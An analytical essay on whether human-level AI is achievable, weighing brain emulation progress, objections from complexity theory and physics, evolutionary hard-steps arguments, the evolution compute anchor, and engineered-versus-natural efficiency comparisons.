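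Landgrebe and Smith also address a physicist's version of Chalmers's argument. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a quantum computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture. They add that using it would require the equations and the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure, and that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one of the many courses a life might take.

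They are surely right about the particles, but an emulation in Chalmers's sense doesn't need to copy them. Molecules in a living brain constantly jostle at random and neurons die, yet the person is recognisably the same the next morning. Whatever intelligence depends on must survive this, which suggests that a much coarser copy would be enough. Landgrebe and Smith point out that drugs and psychiatric illness badly disrupt thinking, so some of the fine chemistry clearly matters. How much of it matters is an open question in biology that mathematics can't settle in advance.

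The objection about reproducing a single course of life gives Chalmers most of what he needs, because a person is also just one course of life. Predicting what a particular woman will say at dinner next March is different from saying something sensible at dinner. Similarly, a weather model can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but it can generate year after year of realistic weather.

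Landgrebe and Smith describe AGI in their abstract as "mathematically impossible". Later they grant that simulating the brain may be possible in principle, and say only that people will never obtain the necessary models in practice. Their real claim is therefore about what people can achieve, and the brain is weak evidence against it. Flight is a more useful comparison, because the air around a wing is turbulent and, by their definition, a complex system. The Wrights had no adequate model of it, but they managed to fly using tables of measurements and some rough theory. Partial models may not be enough for AGI, but the argument about complexity doesn't rule them out.

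### Learning to behave like a person from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that no one could ever produce human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour, because the computation needed grows too fast as the situations get more complicated. They did not claim that human-like AI is physically impossible.

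Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, reproduces their definitions. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

chance of an acceptable behaviour ≥ (acceptable behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + ε

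Here ε is a small margin that may shrink, though not too quickly, as the situations take longer to describe. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are acceptable, random guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time. The task sounds very easy, but van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that it is intractable.

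Their proof compares it with another problem. Someone receives strings of ones and zeros, each labelled yes or no, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which. Complexity theorists have good reason to think that no fast method can always do this. But Dr Ingenia could do it by running her learning method on the strings and checking whether it beat the coin. If the theorists are right, her method can't exist either.

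Guerzhoy found the gap in the proof. The coin-tossing problem is hard because the labels may come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one designed to be unlearnable. The proof therefore rules out a method that learns from every such source, but Dr Ingenia only needs one that learns from people.

How hard it is to learn to label photographs depends on the rule behind the labels. A short program with a 128-bit key can produce labels that look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, and trying all the keys at a billion billion a second would take about ten trillion years. But if the label only says whether a photograph is brighter or darker than average, a laptop can learn the rule in moments. If we could replace "human behaviour" with "labels on photographs" in the same proof, it would show that both tasks are intractable. Guerzhoy makes this point with ImageNet,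 a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012.

Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, sentences follow grammar and chess players mostly make legal moves. To repair the theorem, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, show that it resembles a cipher more than a photograph, and deal with learning methods that suit its structure. Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can do this, but has not proved that human behaviour is learnable either.

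The brain's existence is only a partial answer to the theorem. It shows that something like a program of modest size can behave like a person, but van Rooij and colleagues can accept that, because their claim is about how hard it is to find one. Children are more relevant to that claim, because a child learns to talk and act like the people around it within a few years, partly from their example. Human behaviour therefore can't be as hard as a cipher for every learner to work out. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so to defend his second argument, which starts from evolution, Chalmers has to say how much of evolution's search an engineer would need to repeat.

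### Brooks's passengers on the 747

Even someone who rejects all three objections has learned only that machine intelligence is possible. In his 1991 paper *Intelligence Without Representation*, Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, made fun of trying to get from that knowledge to a design. In his parable, a time machine takes researchers working on "artificial flight" in the 1890s to the 1980s, where they spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747 before returning to their own time.

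They are delighted, because they now know that flight is possible on a grand scale. They start copying what they saw and make good progress on reclining seats and double-glazed windows. The seat builders use solid steel. Somebody suggests hollow tubes to save weight, but the others reason that if such a huge machine can fly, weight can't be a problem. They also give up studying aerodynamics, because none of the fellow passengers they questioned knew anything about it.

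A 747 is much better evidence than an albatross that a heavy machine can fly, and it would have refuted Le Conte's argument about weight. Yet the researchers come back worse engineers, because they treat what they happened to see as the cause of flight and everything else as unimportant.

Brooks criticized AI research that copied what people notice about their own thinking, such as reasoning step by step with symbols. People are unaware of most of what their brains do, including the processing behind sight and balance, so their accounts of how they think are incomplete. He wanted researchers to start with simple robots that could sense and move about in the real world, much as insects do.

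The time travellers in the parable also include a few connectionists, as researchers on neural networks then called themselves. They see an engine with its cover off and can think of nothing else afterwards. Brooks was mocking people who had glimpsed one part of the brain and got carried away. But neural networks turned out to be the most productive idea that AI researchers have borrowed from the brain, so a partial glimpse can be useful if it happens to be of an important part.

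### Copying a brain neuron by neuron

One way to avoid choosing the wrong features is to copy all of them. Whole brain emulation, the attempt to do this in a computer, is the most literal reading of Chalmers's second premise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines emulation more strictly than Chalmers did. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory or report that it was missing.

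Researchers have to record the activity of neurons in a living animal, map the connections between them after it dies, and build a model that fits both. The map is called a connectome. The table shows their progress on maps and recordings, mostly using Zanichelli and colleagues' figures from autumn 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of connections | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half |
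| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with checking under way | About 80 per cent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 160,000 with nerve cord | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Very small regions, in hospital patients |

The fly map has since improved. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that on 8 June 2026 Nature published a map that joins one fly's brain to its nerve cord, which does roughly what the spinal cord does in a person. In the human sample, by contrast, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells.

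Brain mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The mouse figure agrees with a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives that estimate as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing errors. Since most of the cost is for correcting errors, better AI could reduce it greatly.

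A complete map would still leave out much of what a model needs. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the strength or delay of each connection or the electrical properties of the neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain anyway, by giving every neuron the same properties and multiplying every connection count by one constant, which they found by trial and error. The model correctly predicted some of the circuits that flies use for feeding and grooming. This surprisingly good result for such a crude model supports the view that a copy can leave out a lot.

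The roundworm, by contrast, is a reason for caution. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of its 302 neurons for 40 years, and models now reproduce some of its behaviour, but nobody has emulated it faithfully. The second premise therefore depends on more than having the wiring diagram.

Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to detect each neuron firing. Researchers very rarely have both a recording and a map of the same animal's brain. Most models also omit the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and the field has no standard test of whether an emulation is faithful. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a short summary of the same project, concludes that the main barrier is experimental data, ahead of hardware or algorithms. A simple model of a mouse brain would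 need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which four to seven of the largest AI chips could hold.

Researchers are more hopeful about small animals. A project to emulate a brain of under a million neurons might cost a few hundred million dollars and succeed within the decade. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, scientists estimate that simulating the brain of a fly or a zebrafish larva will take three to eight years, and a human brain "a few decades". The people making these estimates work in the field and want funding for it. The human estimate also depends on a method that doesn't exist yet. Physical limits will probably prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a large brain, so researchers would have to work out what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules.

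Stanford has begun a project that avoids this problem by not trying to model single neurons. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments in which volunteers watch, listen and answer questions while scanners record their brain activity from outside the skull. The scientists plan to collect data for five years and train a predictive model on it, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Even if it works, the model will be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, because the scanners can't pick out individual neurons.

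### The fly "upload" of March 2026

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, appeared to move well ahead of all this. It released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding, controlled by what the company called a complete brain emulation, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). The chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly.

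*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, rebuts the claim. Programmers had already written the walking and grooming into the virtual body, and Shiu's brain model only switched these routines on and off. The glowing neurons in the video came from a second model, of the visual system. A random signal sent to such a body could also have produced what looked like normal fly behavior.

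Two weeks later, another group made the point experimentally by training a neural network based on the roundworm's connectome to control the body of a virtual fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents this as a warning about deep learning, which can adjust a network until almost any wiring works. The warning also applies to more careful work, such as *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, in which Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with exactly the fly's wiring to move a simulated fly's body. Because a network with a worm's wiring can also be trained to control a fly's body, successful walking is weak evidence that a model works as a fly's brain does.

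When a new map of the male fly's nervous system came out later in the year, hobbyists made virtual flies play video games and trade cryptocurrency. Mineault looked at the code he could find. The fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. Getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop from senses to muscles is still a research problem.

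### Abilities for which the brain is no longer the evidence

The AI systems that people use in 2026 did not come from any of this copying. Max Schons, who led the brain-emulation project, told the Allen Institute that language models are in a sense brain simulators, since they reproduce some human behaviour with a different architecture. They show directly that machines can do parts of what AGI would require, just as the hydrogen bomb showed that people could produce fusion, so the brain is no longer needed as evidence that those parts are possible.

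Mathematical research is now one of those things. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, open for decades. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In ordinary three-dimensional space, every operator maps some line into itself, as a rotation does its axis. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space must also map some smaller part of the space into itself. An internal Claude model built an operator that doesn't. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

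Penrose singled out mathematical insight as something computation could never provide, but a program on ordinary chips has now produced a proof that eluded mathematicians for decades. One proof doesn't refute his argument about Gödel's theorem, which was more general. However, that argument is no longer much of a reason to doubt that computers can do original mathematics.

Landgrebe and Smith, writing two months earlier, dismissed the evidence from AI test scores, with some justification. When OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing in a popular programming test, it found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, and several companies' models could recite some of the answers from memory. Landgrebe and Smith predicted that AI systems would fail on material absent from their training. But there was no solution to the invariant subspace problem for a model to memorise.

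They could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike the open-ended situations they had in mind. That distinction is fair, and much human work is open-ended. A nurse who joins a new ward has to learn its routines from a few colleagues, calm a frightened patient, notice that another looks slightly worse than an hour ago, and lift a third without hurting anyone. Machines can do parts of this job, but the human brain is still the only working example of something that can do all of it.

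## Allowing for the evolutionary search that produced the brain

The human brain evolved through several hundred million years of natural selection on animals with nervous systems. Its existence shows that intelligence is possible. Chalmers also argues from its evolutionary history that a search without foresight can find intelligence.

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long.
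3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The second premise is based on the idea that people can plan, so they should reach the same result much faster than a process that can't. Chalmers concedes that someone could object that evolution needed enormous luck. He responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise safer, but anyone who suspects that evolution was that lucky will now reject the first.

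Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine this doubt about luck in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They separate two versions of the argument from evolution. One is that evolution's success shows the problem isn't terribly hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The other is that engineers could rerun evolution on fast computers. Both assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, but we can't infer that from the fact that people exist.

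### Why every mind finds that evolution succeeded

Suppose a trillion planets have life. On an easy hypothesis, minds like ours evolve on half of them. On a hard hypothesis, they evolve on one in a billion, or only 1,000 planets. A visitor who picks a planet at random and finds minds there has strong evidence for the easy hypothesis, because that result is 500 million times as likely if it is true (0.5 ÷ 10⁻⁹).

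Even if only one planet in a billion produces minds, every mind finds itself on such a planet, so the Earth is not a random sample. All 1,000 civilisations could truthfully state Chalmers's original first premise, but they would all be wrong to infer that evolution produces intelligence easily. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because observers can find themselves only on worlds where observers evolved.

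Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observation selection effect. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers.

Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to show how self-indication changes the odds. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Before checking their room number, someone who uses self-sampling alone gives heads and tails equal odds, while someone who also uses self-indication favours tails by 100 to 1. Both then learn that their number is between 1 and 10. Everyone has such a number after heads, but only one person in a hundred does after tails, so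 both should multiply their odds on heads by 100. The person using self-sampling alone then favours heads by 100 to 1, while the person who also uses self-indication gives even odds.

In the trillion-planet example, a forecaster who starts at even odds and uses self-sampling stays at even odds, because all evolved minds see the same thing on both hypotheses. A forecaster who uses self-indication multiplies the odds by the ratio of planets with minds, which number 500 billion on the easy hypothesis and 1,000 on the other. The result is 500 million to 1 for the easy hypothesis, the same as the visitor's answer.

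Self-indication would rescue Chalmers's argument, but it would do so almost regardless of the biology. Shulman and Bostrom consider a version of the hard hypothesis in which only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces minds. Even if all the other evidence favoured this hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis is false. By the same rule, anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like themselves exist must become certain that they do. A forecaster who finds this hard to accept should look for biological evidence that also holds up under self-sampling.

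### Flight, crows and octopuses

Evidence is free of this bias if people would have been here to see it either way. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. None of our ancestors flew, so people could have evolved on a planet where nothing did. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar case, echolocation. Suppose it evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth then multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis relative to the first by 100. The same reasoning applies to flight, and its four separate origins make a fluke even less likely.

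In this respect, birds were a better natural example for the inventors of the airplane than brains are for AI researchers. Stars are a good example too, because although people couldn't have evolved without the Sun, they can see many other stars.

Human-level intelligence evolved once, in our own lineage, the only one where we were certain to find it. Some of its ingredients also evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses use tools and have good memories. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split off about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem to be about as clever as apes.

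These animals are evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a crow's without extraordinary luck. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three interpretations of this evidence. The first is that human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve. The second is that there may be a hard step between a crow or chimpanzee and a person. The third is that the wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, which we see only because planets without one never produced observers.

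Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which animals inherited from a shared ancestor. Nervous systems may likewise depend on some early, lucky innovation.

The lack of a second human-level species is only weak evidence for a hard step between crow-level and human-level intelligence. A species with technology can crowd out any rival, as modern humans may have done to the Neanderthals. The first species to reach human level would therefore usually be the only one, even if getting there from crow level were easy.

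### Carter's hard steps

The timing of human evolution is another clue to how hard the search was. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that people had appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's 10-billion-year life. He saw no reason for the time evolution typically needs to produce observers to be close to a star's lifetime. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. Carter thought it was most likely much longer, in which case most planets would never produce observers and the few that did would tend to do so late.

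He explained the long wait by hard steps. A hard step is one that evolution must take to produce observers but that would take longer, on average, than the time available. The chance of completing one hard step by time t is roughly proportional to t, so the chance of completing n of them in order is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets that succeed at some point in their habitable lifetime T,

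share that have succeeded by time t = (t ÷ T)ⁿ

By recent estimates, the Earth will remain habitable for only another one or two billion years. If 4.4 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years have passed, and producing observers takes seven hard steps, then only 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of the planets that produce observers would have done so as early as the Earth did. With a hundred steps, only about one in 5 billion would have. Carter first suggested one or two hard steps, but later proposed a higher number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

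The dates suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, imagines people trying to open five locks by trial and error within an hour, and supposes that we hear only about those who succeed. Even if one lock would take a million years to open on average, the people who succeeded would have opened it in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours. Similarly, an evolutionary step that occurs on one planet in ten could leave the same record as one that occurs on one planet in a trillion.

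The model does tell AI researchers something about where the luck could have been. If there were five hard steps and the last was the arrival of people, the other four should be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about

4 × 6 million ÷ 4,500 million ≈ 0.5 per cent

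So there was probably at most one hard step between the ancestral ape and us.

### Whether the steps were hard at all

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) tests Carter's model against the Earth's history, using the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These came about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap was only two or three times the shortest. Hard steps should be spaced roughly evenly, so this pattern is some evidence for the model.

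But Mills and colleagues explain the delay differently. Evolution may have taken each step fairly soon after the environment allowed it. People can't live permanently with less than about 55 per cent of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The atmosphere did not reliably reach such levels until about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through the Earth's history so far. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen, though they need much less of it.

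They also question whether a step that seems to have happened only once must have been improbable. The first lineage to take it may have filled the niche and kept others out. Or several lineages may have taken it, with all but one dying out and leaving no trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a free-living photosynthetic bacterium into a part of themselves, more than a billion years ago. They then realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

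Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-steps model. Oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two steps, which happened before there was much oxygen. And if the rise of oxygen was itself a lucky event, the oxygen explanation still depends on luck, though in geology rather than biology.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend hard steps but choose different ones, the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case, the code and its interpreter are useless without each other. Cells, for example, read their genes with molecular machinery that those genes specify. Both halves must therefore appear together and keep each other stable. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that this is intrinsically difficult. They give a mathematical argument for why it might be, but do not estimate the odds.

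A forecast of AGI depends a lot on which evolutionary steps were hard. A programmer starts with a working computer and doesn't need to wait for oxygen or invent a cell, so it mostly doesn't matter if the first four of the popular candidates were unlikely. Language is more worrying because AGI has to be able to use it, but engineers don't have to evolve it from scratch either, since they can train a machine on the enormous amount of text that people have already written.

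### Costing the search

Even if evolution did not need much luck, its search may have been too big for engineers to repeat. One of the biological anchors in Cotra's 2020 forecast, the evolution anchor, estimates all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out its three inputs:

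10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The estimate covers roughly a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, rounded down to 10¹⁶. The typical animal is a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons. Nematodes are so numerous that, on Cotra's figures, they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s in total, compared with 7 × 10²⁴ for all 7 billion people, and for most of the period there were no people. A million chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 3 trillion years to do the resulting 10⁴¹ FLOP.

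Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate. They estimated that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons in total and allowed ten times that, 10²⁵, for all animals. Their inputs imply a total between about 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, depending on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Cotra's number is therefore close to the bottom of this range.

Critics have since proposed several corrections, most of which Ahuja and Schmidt collected. Two come from the forecaster Ege Erdil. The table adds one case, a separate simulated world for every animal, to show how much the answer can vary.

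| Basis of the estimate | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Nervous systems only (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Plus one shared world, as detailed as the game Minecraft or a model of the atmosphere | Still 10⁴¹ |
| Plus a separate Minecraft world for every animal | 5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Life and its surroundings, atom by atom | 10⁶⁰ |
| Energy reaching the Earth (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| Energy reaching the Earth (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
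| Nervous systems, corrected for luck (Erdil) | 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ |

The simulated worlds are a response to *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022), which argues that anyone rerunning evolution must simulate the animals' surroundings as well as their brains, because neurons need something to react to. A program that learns to play Go, for instance, also has to keep track of the board. The extra computation depends almost entirely on how detailed the world has to be. Dividing the Earth's surface into 10-metre squares and giving each one 10¹² FLOP/s, about as much as a graphics card, would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. That is only half of what the nervous systems need. The correction becomes serious only if each worm needs its own detailed surroundings.

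The energy estimates are instead based on how much computation sunlight could have powered. Erdil starts from Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and then roughly adjusts for the inefficiency of real organisms. Ahuja and Schmidt assume that the Earth turned all the energy it received into computation as efficiently as the human body does. Since most sunlight only warms rocks and water, they regard the result as a safe upper limit.

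Their figure of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP looks much too low for that method. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10³³ joules in a billion years. A person uses about 100 joules a second, so if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each joule supports 10¹³ FLOP, which gives a total of 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Even the lowest estimate they mention for the brain's computation, 10¹² FLOP/s, would give 4 × 10⁴³ FLOP, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on 2 × 10⁴⁰ as a ceiling.

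Erdil's correction for luck returns to the selection effect. He borrows a model by Hanson in which only one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation that spreads through space, after about six hard steps. Engineers could make up for those odds by running evolution for longer, which would take far less computation than running it 10²⁰ times. If the chance of success grows as the sixth power of the run's length, a run about 2,000 times as long raises it by a factor of about 10²⁰ (2,000⁶ is about 6 × 10¹⁹). By this rough reasoning, the computation needed rises by three or four orders of magnitude instead of twenty, and Erdil allows for up to six. He also argues that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter for AGI all evolved within the last 10 million years, since that is too short a time to contain many hard steps.

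### Why engineers may search far more cheaply

Natural selection is an inefficient way to search for intelligence. It favors whatever helps an animal leave offspring, and a bigger brain often doesn't, because it uses a lot of energy and takes longer to mature. Much of the selection in any species acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites that keep evolving. Evolution also keeps producing the same lethal mutations. An engineer could select for reasoning directly, test each candidate in much less than a lifetime, and go back to an earlier design when one stops improving. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but they know of no good way to estimate how many.

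Engineers also have a better method of search. Mutations are blind, and an animal's survival gives very little information about which of its genes helped. When engineers train a neural network, they calculate how a small change to each connection would affect the network's errors, then adjust all the connections at once. For a network with a billion connections, calculating all billion effects takes a few times as much computation as running the network. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thinks evolutionary methods are so much less efficient that the evolution anchor should have a weight of 3 per cent in the forecast, rather than the 10 per cent Cotra gave it.

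Training, however, adjusts the connections in a network whose general design people have already chosen, whereas evolution had to find the design as well. Jennifer Lin, another of Cotra's critics, points out that brains have much more complicated wiring than the networks of 2020 and can change it during life. If AGI needs features like these, engineers may have to search a much larger range of designs, and nobody knows how to estimate what that search would require.

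Still, the results so far suggest that engineers need far less computation than evolution used. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes perform that much computation in two seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt find it hard to take the anchor seriously when so little computation has produced so much. GPT-4 was not AGI, and it learned from text written by people whose brains evolution had already produced. But engineers can use that text, so they don't have to repeat the evolution behind it.

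## Measuring engineered devices against natural ones and deciding which gaps matter

Even if engineers can skip most of evolution's search, the machine they build may be far less efficient than the natural original. Whether this matters depends on the size of the gap. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that did the same work on 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much, would use $2 of electricity an hour, which many employers would pay. At 100,000 times the brain's power, the electricity would cost $200 an hour, more than most workers earn.

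Two small, informal studies have tried to measure how far engineered devices fall behind natural ones.

### Kidneys, leaves and graphics chips

The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared several devices with the parts of plants and animals that do the same job, and Cotra later used his figures in her forecast. He gave the gaps in orders of magnitude, and the table shows them as multiples.

| Engineered device | Natural counterpart | Measure | Engineered result |
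|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Efficiency | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Water plant | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Factory that turns electricity into liquefied gas | Liver, turning sugar into fat | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 100 times worse |
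| V100 graphics chip, 2017 | Brain | Computation per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 graphics chip, 2017 | Brain | Energy spent making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Digital camera | Eye | Overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Machines that move about | Animals | Energy used | 100 times worse |

Christiano concluded that engineered devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as natural ones for the same performance, and that manufacturing adds a further gap of 100 to 10,000 times. He had expected the gaps to be larger and to vary more.

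The kidney shows how rough these numbers are. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient needs it for about 10 of the 168 hours in a week, so on average it uses about

2.8 kilowatts × 10 ÷ 168 ≈ 170 watts

Kidneys make up about 0.5 per cent of the body's weight. Christiano guessed that they use a similar share of its 80 watts, or about half a watt, which puts the machine 340 times behind. But kidneys work unusually hard for their size and take around 8 per cent of the body's resting energy. That reduces the gap to

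170 ÷ (80 × 0.08) ≈ 27

A few dialysis sessions a week clean the blood only about a tenth as well as healthy kidneys, which work continuously. The machine therefore needs about 270 times as much energy as kidneys to do the same amount of cleaning. Christiano's figure is about right, but only because two errors cancel.

His manufacturing figures are weaker. He divided the $15,000 price of a dialysis machine among the 15 patients who could share it, then converted the resulting $1,000 into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. This gives 20,000 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 0.2 for the calories in a kidney. He cut the resulting ratio of 100,000 to about 10,000 because the price includes licences and other costs that have little to do with making the machine. Even so, the method compares a price that includes wages, patents and profits with the calories in an organ.

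Solar panels show how much the method of estimating manufacturing energy can distort a comparison with nature. By Christiano's method, a panel takes 11 years to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Studies that add up the energy actually used usually find that it takes about a year. The fastest-growing water plants double in half a day, so the gap between panels and plants is closer to a factor of 1,000 than 10,000.

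Christiano estimates that making animal tissue takes roughly 1 kilowatt-hour per kilogram, while making industrial materials takes between 1 and 20. Engineers are therefore not far behind nature at making bulk materials. They are much further behind when a product needs fine structure throughout, as a kidney or a brain does.

Christiano's table doesn't always match his notes. It lists the gas factory as 100 times worse than the liver, but in his notes the factory takes 20,000 hours to recover the energy used to make it and the liver takes 12, a ratio of nearly 1,700. Any entry could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The choice of devices also affects the typical gap. As Christiano says, an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the original is often useless to a patient, so nobody invests in building one and it never appears in a comparison like this. Leaving out such devices makes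 engineers look better than they are, but the list also leaves out jobs that no animal does, such as flying faster than sound, which makes them look worse.

### Two animals and nine flying machines

In *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares a monarch butterfly and a wandering albatross with nine flying machines. It measures the distance each flyer covers per unit of energy, and that figure multiplied by the flyer's total mass.

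The table gives the study's middle estimates for eight of the eleven. The last column multiplies distance by the number of people on board, assuming 150 in the Airbus and 400 in the Boeing.

| Flyer | Distance per energy (m/kJ) | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | People × distance per energy (person-m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 | 0 |
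| *Spirit of Butts' Farm*, model airplane | 32 | 0.12 | 0 |
| *Gossamer Albatross* | 3.3 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Paramotor (paraglider with a propeller) | 0.36 | 0.079 | 0.36 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.13 | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.0078 | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

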